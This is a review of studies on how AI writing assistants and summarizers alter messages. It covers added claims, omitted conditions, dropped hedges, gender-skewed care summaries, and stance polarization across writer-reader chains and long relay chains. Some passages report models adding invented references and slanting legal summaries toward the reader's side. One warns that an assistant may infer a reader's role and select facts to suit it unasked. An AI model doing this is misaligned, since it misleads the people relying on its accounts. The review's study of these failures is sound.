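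It is unclear how often this happens. Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of light editing that reversed or softened a conclusion, but they measure change in whole essays by the distance between embeddings, which cannot reliably distinguish a changed position from changed wording. Their models also received an expert's comments on each essay, which encouraged edits beyond grammar. That may be why Chen and Chen's grammar requests did much less damage.

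A changed word is harder to catch when the sentences around it have also been reworded. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one alteration in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "often" with "always", and asked four AI judges whether the meaning was intact. When the rest of the passage was untouched, the judges wrongly approved between 0% and 45% of the altered versions. After one of the four judge models had reworded the surrounding sentences, they approved between 23% and 79%. One judge approved a passage although its output mentioned the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

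Adding a short checklist to the instructions, with items such as certainty, frequency and scope, reduced the errors to one or none for three of the judges and to 19 out of 80 for the fourth. Kaliutau did not test whether the checklist also makes judges reject good paraphrases. The model that did the rewording had instructions to keep every claim, but 20 of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau reviewed showed a possible change in meaning beyond the planted one.

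### From notes to paragraphs

When the sender supplies only notes, the AI writer has to add material to fill out the message. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email replies on phones, found that people's replies were 77% longer when AI generated the whole message than when they wrote without AI, and 27% longer when AI helped with single sentences.

Some of the extra text is courtesy, but some of it adds claims. "Testing went well overall" in the pump engineer's email wasn't in any of the three bullets. Abdulhai and colleagues show a student's paragraph that compared self-driving cars to *Back to the Future*. The expanded version dropped the film and added the opinion that the cars' spread "presents a complex dual potential". *CLEAR* (2025) includes a small manual check of arguments improved by Llama 3.1, which found that the model had added invented references where the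 original cited some.

When an AI writer expands a sender's notes into an email, it can keep every bullet and still add claims the sender never made. An expanded message therefore also needs the support check, with its claims checked against the notes.

Röttger and colleagues found that expanding a writer's bullets into a paragraph also changes the reader's impression of the writer more than editing the writer's full paragraph does. Across 20 rating scales, the average change was about 10 points for expansion and 5 to 6 points for editing. Writers were told to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed something in only 23% of cases, and mostly very little. Warning a new group of writers about the distortions made no measurable difference.

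Röttger and colleagues tested an instruction to preserve the writer's position on paragraphs expanded from bullets, and it didn't help either. They also generated several drafts and used models trained on the readers' ratings to choose the one closest to the writer's position, which cut the exaggeration of opinions by 55%. But writers then preferred the AI version to their own only 49% of the time, down from 59%, apparently in part because the chosen drafts also made them sound less confident and less clear. A company that selects its AI writer by user satisfaction may therefore end up with one that distorts opinions more.

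### Effort as a signal

A well-written message used to show that someone had spent time on it. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative because not everyone finds it worth sending. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured what happened to one such signal on Freelancer.com, where coders apply for small jobs with a short proposal and a bid. They scored how closely each proposal fitted the job and used click data to estimate how long the applicant had worked on it.

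Before language models became common, applicants who spent more time on their proposals wrote ones that fitted the job better, and they were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Improving a proposal's fit by one standard deviation raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on a site where the bids studied ran from $30 to $250. By 2024 the same improvement was worth about $15 or less, even though the average proposal fitted its job better than before. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that fitted the job better had taken less time to write.

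Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, because the simulated employers saw only bids and basic profile information. Real employers can look for evidence that is harder to produce with AI. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) gives the example of a supervised work trial and cites research in which employers came to rely more on work histories.

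Something similar probably happens between colleagues, although Galdin and Silbert did not study them. A manager who received a careful two-page objection to a plan could once infer that somebody cared enough to spend an afternoon on it. Now the same objection may have taken a minute to write, and a manager who knows this has less reason to treat it differently from a passing remark.

Readers care about effort when they can see who did the writing. USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications* describes a study in which 1,100 people read managers' emails with the AI-written parts marked. Light AI editing hardly lowered readers' opinions of the managers, but they judged managers who had left most of the writing to AI to be uncaring and less competent. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the AI-written parts were not marked, and readers playing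 a game with real money entrusted slightly more to the AI-assisted writers, about 1.6 pence out of 20.

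## What AI summarizers leave out

AI summaries more often leave out something important than say something false. Clinicians who checked 147 AI summaries of patients' charts flagged 46 omissions but only 5 statements that the chart did not support, according to figures cited in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026). The gap was much smaller for GPT-4, an older model. Omissions appeared in 47% of its summaries of emergency department visits, and unsupported statements appeared in 42%.

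Lin and colleagues also looked for omissions in summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, wrote of 25 hospital stays. For each stay, their program picked ten sentences from the patient's notes that seemed important and that the summary did not cover. On average, at least one of two doctors confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful omissions. Requiring only one doctor to agree is a lenient standard, but the doctors saw only those ten sentences for each stay, so they could not have found every omission.

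### Missing arguments in court opinions

Elaraby and Litman compared omissions with errors in longer texts, using ARC, their method for checking arguments fact by fact. Eight small open-weight models (1 to 14 billion parameters) summarized 1,049 Canadian court opinions and 40 computer graphics papers. Annotators had already marked the sentences that make up the important arguments, such as those stating the legal issue, the court's reasons and its conclusion. The summaries left out 28% to 56% of the facts in these arguments, depending on the summarizing model and the AI judge that checked them, and got fewer than 6% wrong.

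A length limit alone can't explain these gaps, because the models had as many words for each opinion as the person who summarized it. On the full set of opinions, the best model scored about 72% for coverage and the human summaries scored 98%. That comparison favors the human summaries, since they largely determined which arguments counted as important. For the papers, where annotators rated the importance of each sentence separately, the human summaries scored 81% to 84%, depending on the judge, and the best model scored 80% to 81%.

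Court opinions are harder partly because their argument is hard to find. The marked sentences make up only about 8% of an opinion, compared with 74% of a paper. A long email thread with one binding condition is probably more like the opinion.

### Why a passage disappears

The simplest reason AI summarizers leave things out is a length limit, which can be severe in email. Aira's *AI email summaries* and BuzzStream's *AI-Generated Email Summaries* report on a joint test from the spring of 2026. Aira is a PR agency and BuzzStream sells software for contacting journalists, so both benefit if clients worry about what AI does to their pitches. They sent test pitches to Google, Apple and Microsoft accounts and collected 628 summaries. Gmail's averaged 29 words, Apple's 50 and Microsoft Copilot's 157. For one 823-word pitch, a Gmail summary of average length would have one word for every 28 in the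 original, so even a very good model would have to leave out nearly everything.

Aira's headline claim that up to a third of the summaries misrepresented the email is based on Apple's rate of 33%. Microsoft's rate was 30% and Google's was 11%. Google's may be lower partly because a 29-word summary contains fewer statements that could be wrong. In one case, an expert had recommended keeping a car "as charged as possible - around 40-80% is ideal", and the summary included only "charging to 40-80%".

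Where a passage appears also affects whether a summarizer includes it. In the email test, 87% of the content of Gmail's summaries came from the first half of the email, as did 82% of Apple's and 65% of Copilot's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who write pitches put the important points first, and a careful human summary would also draw mostly on the first half.

ARC is a better test because important arguments can appear anywhere in a court opinion. All eight models drew mostly on the beginning and end of the text. The later the important arguments came on average, the less of them the summary covered, although the correlation was weak (−0.14 to −0.21 on the full set of opinions). The papers showed no consistent effect, probably because the human summaries drew on much the same parts of the text as the models did.

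AI summarizers may leave out everything outside the body of the email. BuzzStream found that none of the three systems used information from graphics or attachments, although Copilot usually mentioned that an attachment existed. If the pump engineer puts the condition for shipping in an attached test report, the manager who reads the summary will probably not learn of it.

The type of content also affects what models include. Elaraby and Litman found that models covered the conclusions in the court opinions better than the issues or reasons, even among arguments of similar length and position. A reader of such a summary learns what the court decided but less about why, which makes it difficult to judge whether the decision applies to another case.

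Lin and colleagues' study suggests that a general-purpose model is not very good at predicting what a specialist needs. They trained a small model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences doctors had carried over from the notes into their own summaries. They compared it with a system in which GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rated the importance of each sentence. Both systems used the same model to check whether a summary covered each sentence. Doctors confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary from the list produced with the trained model and 3.3 from the list produced with GPT-5-mini.

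An instruction like "summarize this" doesn't specify the reader. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, either with no role in the prompt or for a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one of the parties. The role changed which facts the summary included. Summaries for the parties' lawyers were more selective than those for judges and tended to favor the reader's side, despite instructions to address counterarguments. The role also affected length. OpenAI's o1 averaged 337 words per criminal case with no role and 670 for a defense lawyer.

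A defense lawyer who asks for help with a defense wants a selective summary. But if the lawyer forwards the summary without the prompt, a colleague may not realize it is selective. Cho and colleagues also warn that an assistant may infer the reader's role from earlier conversations and select facts to suit it without being asked.

### Meetings and newer models

The ARC models are small and date from 2024, and stronger models omit less. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 114 city council meetings, company meetings and White House press briefings. Zhong, Wang and Zhang work for Cisco, which sells the Webex meeting software. Two AI judges compared each summary with a list of about 26 points and decisions it should cover.

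| Model | Points covered | Points missed per meeting | Claims per summary | Claims marked inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80% | 5.3 | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 3.2 | 37 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 1.2 | 40 | 18 |

GPT-5.1 missed far fewer points, but it also wrote more and had more claims marked inaccurate. The share of claims marked inaccurate hardly changed, and the models' differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

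Many of the claims judged inaccurate may be true. The judges checked them against the list rather than the transcript, so they could count a correct detail as an error if it was too minor for the list. This happened often with the press briefings. For the company meetings, where people had reviewed the lists, the judges accepted 70% to 72% of the claims.

The 94% may also be too high. Two models, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, drafted the lists, and people fully reviewed only the 22 lists for company meetings. GPT-5.1 is closely related to GPT-5 and may tend to select the same points.

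Newer models don't always write more complete summaries. In a later run with the same judges and measures, GPT-5.4 covered 85% of the points in council meetings and 92% in company meetings, compared with 90% and 96% for GPT-5.1. Anyone who relies on a summarizer should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

### Lost qualifications

A summary can cover a point and still drop the words that limit it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied this in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles that the models had summarized, and looked for three ways of making a conclusion broader:

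- dropping the group or quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients in general
- changing the past tense to the present, so that "was associated with" becomes "is associated with"
- turning a finding into a recommendation

One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary left out the 26 weeks and the placebo, and a doctor could easily read it as advice.

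Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this kind to begin with. The table gives the number of summaries that had one, for the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025:

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
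| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Telling the model "do not introduce any inaccuracies" made the summaries worse for every model in the table that received this request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about why. They recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts did. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. People usually can't change this setting in a chat window, but someone building a chain often can.

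These counts include many harmless changes. A reader is unlikely to make a worse decision because a summary has "is associated" where the abstract had "was associated". The models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. AI summarizers do still drop qualifications, though, as a more recent study of hedges in medical records shows.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) used a program to find 9,184 places in 1,200 clinical documents where a writer had marked how certain a finding was, as in "possible pneumonia". Three models from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) then summarized the documents for a clinician taking over the patient's care. About half of the findings were still in the summaries. Of these, only 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, while 38% to 42% became plain statements of fact and only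 about 2% became less certain.

The models seem able to recognize hedges. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash single sentences and asked it to rate how certain each finding was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. When summarizing, it apparently prioritizes brevity over keeping a word like "possible".

The exact percentages may be unreliable. About a third of the marked findings are plain denials, such as "no pneumonia", rather than hedges. The models probably didn't often turn these into "pneumonia", so either they handled real hedges worse than the average suggests or the automatic scoring made mistakes. People checked 891 of the marked findings and found that the program had extracted 82% correctly.

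Zhong and colleagues' meeting test could miss dropped hedges because its judges compared summaries with lists that models had drafted. If a hedge was already missing from the list, a summary without it would pass. The test therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the result above, even though only about 1% of the claims marked inaccurate had the label "changed certainty".

### What a specific instruction can do

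Du and colleagues also tried a longer instruction. It told the models to rely only on the source, to add no new diagnoses and to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The share of surviving findings with the right certainty rose to between 56% and 63%, and more findings survived in the first place. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of findings that reached the reader with their certainty intact:

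| Model | Basic instruction | Instruction to preserve uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24% | 33% |

This is a large gain for a few extra sentences, though most of the marked findings were still lost or altered. Some of those probably did not belong in a short summary.

Vaguer instructions worked less well. Asking for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. When Elaraby and Litman told four models to focus on the key arguments, coverage of the court opinions rose slightly for two and fell for the other two, and coverage of the papers fell for all four. This is probably because "accurate" and "key" don't specify what to keep, whereas "keep uncertain statements uncertain" does. But the three studies used different models and texts, so nobody has tested this explanation directly.

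The pump manager might get a better summary with an instruction such as "List every condition on shipping, every objection and who raised it, and keep words such as 'probably'." But the manager has to know beforehand which kinds of details matter, and an instruction written to preserve delivery dates may not help preserve a safety complaint.

### The same notes about a man and a woman

Summarizers can also leave out different details depending on whom the text describes. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this with London social workers' real notes on the needs of 617 older people. Rickman made a second version of each note that differed only in the person's gender. Two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two older models then summarized both versions.

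Llama 3 treated men and women alike on every measure. Gemma used about 5% more words related to physical health in its summaries about men, and 8% more related to mental health. It described a man as "disabled" 18 times and a woman once. It wrote that one man had been in hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but that a woman with identical notes had "subsequent health complications". It described another man as having a "complex medical history", while its summary for his female counterpart mentioned that she lived in a town house.

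Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men. Together, the four models added a medical term that was not in the notes 18 times in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the difference came mainly from leaving out or blurring women's conditions.

Care managers use such records to decide who gets help and how soon, so the omissions could affect the services women receive, although Rickman did not measure actual decisions. A manager reading summaries one at a time would be unlikely to notice the problem, because "subsequent health complications" is true and the manager never sees the version about a man. Newer models have since replaced Gemma and Llama 3, but the test is easy to repeat with any model by changing one detail about the person, summarizing both versions and comparing what is missing. An organization could do the same with a sender's job title or department.

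### Compared with human summaries

People omit things too, and AI summaries are sometimes better than human ones. Peters and Chin-Yee quote an earlier study of clinical texts, which found summaries from the best-adapted models "preferable to human summaries in terms of completeness and correctness". Those models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models. In the ARC study, the best small model nearly matched people on scientific papers.

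Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect.

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A model can include more of the facts than a person does and still drop more of the words that limit them. Human summarizers also vary. *Journal Watch* authors are specialists writing for other specialists, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a university press office might exaggerate more.

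Specialists rarely summarize office emails. Without the AI summary, the pump manager would probably skim the thread between meetings, and might also miss the condition on shipping. None of these studies compared AI summaries with skimming. One difference is that managers know when they have skimmed a thread, and may go back to check it before promising the customer a date.

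## Whether the sender's position survives one writer and one summarizer

Most of the experiments so far tested either an AI writer or an AI summarizer. Liu and colleagues used both and tracked the sender's *stance*, or position on a proposition.

The experiment used 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax". For each one, the AI writer had to argue for one of five positions, from "agree strongly" through "neutral" to "disagree strongly", in at most 100 words and without naming the position. A fresh call to the same model then judged which of the five positions the argument took. Each model repeated this 100 times for every position on every proposition, for a total of 56,000 runs per model.

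The reader in this experiment picks a letter and doesn't write a summary. The closest real use is probably when an organization has AI sort employees' comments by how strongly they support a plan.

### The transition matrix

Liu and colleagues put the results in a *transition matrix*. It has a row for each position that goes in and a column for each position that comes out, and each cell holds the probability of that outcome. Here is an invented example with only three positions:

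| Position given to the writer | Read as "agree strongly" | Read as "agree" | Read as "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Agree | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Each row adds up to 1. The diagonal cells (0.9, 0.4 and 0.7) give the probability that a position comes back unchanged. The *stance preservation rate* is the average of the diagonal, (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67. The other cells give the probability of each change in position. The largest, 0.6, means that mild support usually came back as strong support.

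With five positions, and *Tᵢᵢ* for the diagonal cell in row *i*, the formula is

stance preservation rate = (*T₁₁* + *T₂₂* + *T₃₃* + *T₄₄* + *T₅₅*) ÷ 5,

averaged over the 112 propositions. Random guessing would score 0.2.

The formula weights all five positions equally, but people who send messages may hold mild views more often than strong ones. For GPT-5.4, the shares of positions that come back unchanged (the diagonal) are 0.996 and 0.982 for the two strong positions, 0.147 and 0.136 for the two mild ones, and 0.703 for neutral, which average 0.593. If 60% of senders held mild positions, 20% held strong positions and 20% were neutral, with the mild and strong groups each split evenly between the two sides, only 42% of positions would come back unchanged.

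### Right side, wrong strength

None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the default prompts. The third column of this table, calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures, uses a more lenient score. It treats "agree" and "agree strongly" as the same position, and likewise for disagreement, but a neutral position still has to stay neutral.

| Model | Exact position kept | Side kept | Side reversed |
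|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 95% | under 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68% | 89% | 7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 67% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 92% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 84% | 10% |
| Qwen3-A3B | 55% | 83% | 5% |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 52% | 72% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 77% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 68% | 18% |

GPT-5.4 usually got the sender's side right but misstated how strongly they held their position. Suppose 100 employees mildly support a plan, and GPT-5.4 both writes their comments and sorts them. At the average rates in this experiment, it would list about 78 as strong supporters, 15 as mild supporters and 7 or 8 as opponents. A manager reading that list would think employees supported the plan much more strongly than they do.

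Liu and colleagues call this pattern *polarization*, and it was the most common kind of drift for seven of the nine models. All nine models read mild positions as strong more often than they read strong positions as mild, which GPT-5.4 did less than 1% of the time.

Models often read neutral positions as partisan. GPT-5.4 read 30% of its own neutral arguments as taking a side, and GPT-3.5-turbo did so with 69% of its own. Most models rarely made the opposite error of reading an opinion as neutral, and GPT-5.4 almost never did.

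Reversals were the most common kind of drift only for an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and a small one, gemma-3n-E4B. Liu and colleagues noticed that reversals often involved propositions with words such as "ban". They suspect that models sometimes lose track of negations or mistake cautious support for opposition. A model could make the second mistake when an engineer supports a delay but concedes that it will annoy the customer.

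### What the remedies did

Liu and colleagues first tried remedies on GPT-4o-mini. They shuffled the answer options and averaged five readings, gave both calls worked examples, and had the reader choose a position in words before giving its letter. They also tried *reflection*, which meant instructing each call to check its output against the position or argument it had received and revise the output if the two didn't match. The score was 0.57 before these changes and between 0.56 and 0.59 with them. Removing the randomness from the reading step made no difference either.

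They then tested reflection on GPT-5.4, next phrased the check as that of an impartial outside reviewer, and finally had the model reason at medium effort before answering:

| Position given to the writer | Default | Outside reviewer | Outside reviewer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 29.8% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 72.1% | 60.7% |
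| Disagree | 13.6% | 24.4% | 66.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Average | 59.3% | 63.7% | 77.5% |

The last column shows a large improvement for people with mild opinions but a worse result for neutral senders, who now appear to take a side 39% of the time. The share of positions that stayed on the same side hardly changed (92% by default and 91% with reasoning), so the improvement was almost entirely in preserving how strong the opinions were.

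Adding only the outside-reviewer instruction (the middle column) improved the average score, but plain "agree" then came back as some form of disagreement 25% of the time, up from 8%. Adding reasoning as well reduced these reversals to 1%. Liu and colleagues did not test reasoning without the instruction, so reasoning alone may do as well.

### The writer or the reader

A position can change when the model writes the argument or when it reads it. To tell the two apart, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each position. The people worked without AI, and the researchers took their most common answer for each argument as the position it expressed. They attributed a change to the writer if that answer differed from the assigned position, and to the reader if GPT-5.4's reading differed from that answer.

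For plain "disagree", the fault lay with the reader. People recognized all 20 arguments as "disagree", and GPT-5.4 read all 20 as "disagree strongly".

When the sender's position was plain "agree", the writer misstated the position before the summarizing step. People read all 20 arguments as *disagreeing* with abandoning AI. One begins, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." The model could argue for abandoning AI, since people recognized all 20 of the "agree strongly" arguments. But mild support for abandoning something is awkward to express, because softening "abandon it" to "restrict it" means opposing abandonment.

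With neutral arguments, both steps contributed. People thought that 5 of the 20 took a side, and GPT-5.4's reading differed from theirs on 13.

Individual people matched the most common answer 74% of the time, compared with 47% for individual readings by GPT-5.4. The comparison slightly favors the people, because their own votes helped determine that answer, but this can't explain such a large gap. So the arguments contained information about strength that GPT-5.4 failed to use.

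This test covered one atypical proposition. Across all 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 reversed plain "agree" only 8% of the time. It read "disagree" as "disagree strongly" 86% of the time, but the other 111 propositions had no human readers, so nobody knows how much of that shift comes from the reading step.

### How much depends on the five labels

The prompts don't explain how "agree strongly" differs from "agree". A 100-word argument for a higher fuel tax may contain no sign of doubt, so it is reasonable to read it as strong agreement. People also find such judgments hard. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students sorted 40 statements into just three groups (oppose, neutral and support), and all four agreed on only 15 of them.

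Clearer labels probably help but don't solve the problem. *IssueBench* (2025) defines its five labels by what the text contains. A text is "only pro" if it mentions only positive aspects, and "mostly pro" if it also briefly mentions the other side. The best of 13 models still scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although it almost never mistook a "pro" text for a "con" one.

Exaggeration also occurs when the reader can rate a position anywhere from 0 to 1. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had models write short comments on whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads. A separate call to the same model then rated each comment. GPT-5.4's moderate positions were rated as more extreme on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated only opposition to the railway, where a mild 0.35 became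 0.24, and Llama 4 Scout shifted every position toward keeping the roads.

The ratings still tracked the original positions closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. An organization that wants to know who supports a plan most may therefore do better with numerical ratings than with labels. But these results cover only one topic, and a high correlation over the whole range doesn't prove that the ratings separate mild supporters from strong ones.

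### Different models and real messages

Liu and colleagues always used the same model to write and to read. In practice, a sender may write with Gemini in Gmail and the recipient may read with Copilot in Outlook. Liu and colleagues tested neither product.

A model may also exaggerate a position when it reads another model's writing. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had a Google model label the positions in 1,473 short texts by models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, using a seven-point scale. Its label matched the one given by one of the researchers for 62% of the texts and was within one step for 93%. The model's label was more extreme in 391 of the 562 disagreements.

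A more serious limit is that the sender in Liu and colleagues' experiment supplied only a label, so the AI writer had to invent the reasons. The pump engineer, by contrast, wrote "I'd rather wait a week", and an AI writer could have kept that sentence.

AI writers can shift a position even when they have the full text to work from, though not necessarily toward the extremes. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that were told to improve people's social media posts while keeping the voice and meaning. The direction of the shift depended on the topic. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts about feminism toward support and posts about atheism toward opposition, on average. In both cases the group as a whole shifted one way, whereas polarization would have moved supporters and opponents further apart.

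Tsirtsis and colleagues scored each post by how confident a set of classifiers was that it supported the topic, so a post could also score higher because it had become clearer. But greater clarity alone should not push both sides in the same direction. They left posts that changed sides out of their main analysis because they assumed users wouldn't publish them, but including those posts gave similar results.

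Studies of human writers suggest that less strength is lost when people supply their own views. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, human readers found AI-assisted political opinions only slightly more extreme. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, participants who used AI heavily were more likely to write neutral essays. But GPT-4o sorted those essays only into for, against and neutral, so neither study shows how strong an AI reader would have judged the opinions to be. The 59% is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary email, though it is still a good reason not to let an AI summarizer judge how strongly someone feels.

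### Stronger positions and more moderate wording

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) seem to have found convergence rather than polarization. When they passed texts through 100 relays, cautious and confident versions both ended up sounding moderately confident.

The two results are compatible because Ghafouri and Ferrara measured how certain the wording was, while Liu and colleagues measured how far from neutral the reader placed the position. "The evidence suggests that a higher fuel tax would be beneficial" is worded with moderate confidence, but an AI reader might still label it "agree strongly" because it gives no argument against the tax. The tasks also differed. Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays had to pass on the important parts of a text, whereas Liu and colleagues' writer had to argue for a position, which encourages one-sided text.

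Whether positions weaken or strengthen can depend on the task, even when the models and the scale stay the same. Fadel and colleagues had groups of 25 AI agents write about contested topics for ten rounds. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is the strongest position on either side, the agents started at an average of 0.70. Agents that saw only their own previous text ended at 0.60, and agents that also read other agents' texts ended at 0.78. Part of the drop to 0.60 may have occurred because only the first round's instructions included a request to match wording to the strength of the agent's position.

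Liu and colleagues suggest modeling longer chains by applying the transition matrix repeatedly. This would suit a chain that reduces each message to a label and then writes a new argument from that label. If each relay instead receives the previous text, its wording can carry information that the label leaves out, so the matrix alone may predict the outcome poorly.

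## What happens over many relays

Applying a transition matrix repeatedly treats a chain as a *Markov process*, in which the next version depends only on the current one. The same holds when relays pass on whole texts instead of labels, provided each relay receives only the latest version. Researchers have run chains like this for 100 relays or more. Office emails don't pass through that many AI systems, but long chains show the long-run effect of a model's tendencies, and their first few relays offer some evidence about short chains.

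### Why a chain can forget its source message

Take a single hedge, like the "probably" in "can probably ship". Suppose that each relay drops a hedge half of the time, and adds one 5% of the time if there is none. These numbers are invented. The probability that the version after *n* relays contains a hedge is then

- 1/11 + (10/11) × 0.45^*n* if the source message had one
- 1/11 − (1/11) × 0.45^*n* if it did not

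| Relays | Hedge present, if the source had one | Hedge present, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 17% | 8% |
| 5 | 11% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 9% |

After ten relays, a reader who sees "probably" learns almost nothing about whether the engineer was unsure. About one version in eleven contains a hedge, and that rate depends entirely on how the model tends to write.

Each relay multiplies the difference between the two columns by 0.45. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a rule of this form for a yes-or-no signal. If the signal starts with strength μ₀ and each relay preserves a fraction γ of the strength it receives, the strength after *L* relays is γ^*L* × μ₀. Adding relays helps only if some of them bring in new evidence, for example by looking something up.

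Some information can last through many relays. If relays almost never drop or change the name of a city, messages about two different cities will stay distinguishable for a very long time.

Cognitive scientists developed this theory for people, under the name *iterated learning*. Each learner observes what the previous learner produced, forms a hypothesis about the underlying rule (the grammar of a language, say) and produces new examples for the next learner. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed where such a chain ends up if the learners follow Bayes' rule. Let p(*h*) be the *prior*, or how plausible every learner finds hypothesis *h* before seeing any examples. Suppose that the hypotheses at some point in the chain already follow the prior. The examples *d* that learners then produce have the distribution

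p(*d*) = Σ p(*d* | *h*) p(*h*), summed over all hypotheses.

The next learner sees *d* and picks a hypothesis with probability p(*h* | *d*). Averaging over all possible examples gives

Σ p(*h* | *d*) p(*d*) = p(*h*), summed over all examples.

Once a chain reaches the prior, the expectations that all the learners share, it stays there. Under mild conditions every chain approaches the prior, so after many relays the last learner's beliefs depend on those shared expectations and not on the first set of examples.

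Researchers have also tried iterated learning with language models. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), models learned invented words for colored shapes, such as "wipisu", from part of the previous generation's vocabulary. The study used multiple generations because repeated learning can turn a weak bias into a strong effect.

The same practical worry applies to models that relay emails. A slight preference that is hard to notice in one output could determine much of the final message, even though a model doesn't learn a rule from the email it relays and may not have a prior in the sense that a person does.

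### Measuring where a chain settles

Bartlett's method of passing a story from person to person also works with models. An early example is Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield's *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments* (2023), which Perez, Kovač and colleagues cite in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). The model chains favored much the same content as human chains do, including gender stereotypes, threats and social information, and often kept negative information over positive.

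Perez and colleagues sent 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 relays. They ran each text five times for every combination of six models and three instructions. The models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

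end = *I* + *s* × start

If *s* is between −1 and 1, using each chain's final text to start the next brings the value ever closer to *I* ÷ (1 − *s*). Perez and colleagues call this limit the *attractor* and 1 − *s* its strength. With *I* = 2 and *s* = 0.2, for example, the attractor is 2.5 and its strength is 0.8. A text that starts at 10 would be at 4 after the first chain, 2.8 after the second and 2.56 after the third.

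"When LLMs Play the Telephone Game" found an attractor for every model, instruction and property. This finding means less than it seems to, because any slope between −1 and 1 produces an attractor. The differences in strength are more informative. The pull was strongest when models were told to continue the text, weaker when they were told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they were told to rephrase it without changing the meaning. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. Positivity stayed about as varied as in the original texts when the models only rephrased. Length depended on the model. On average, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

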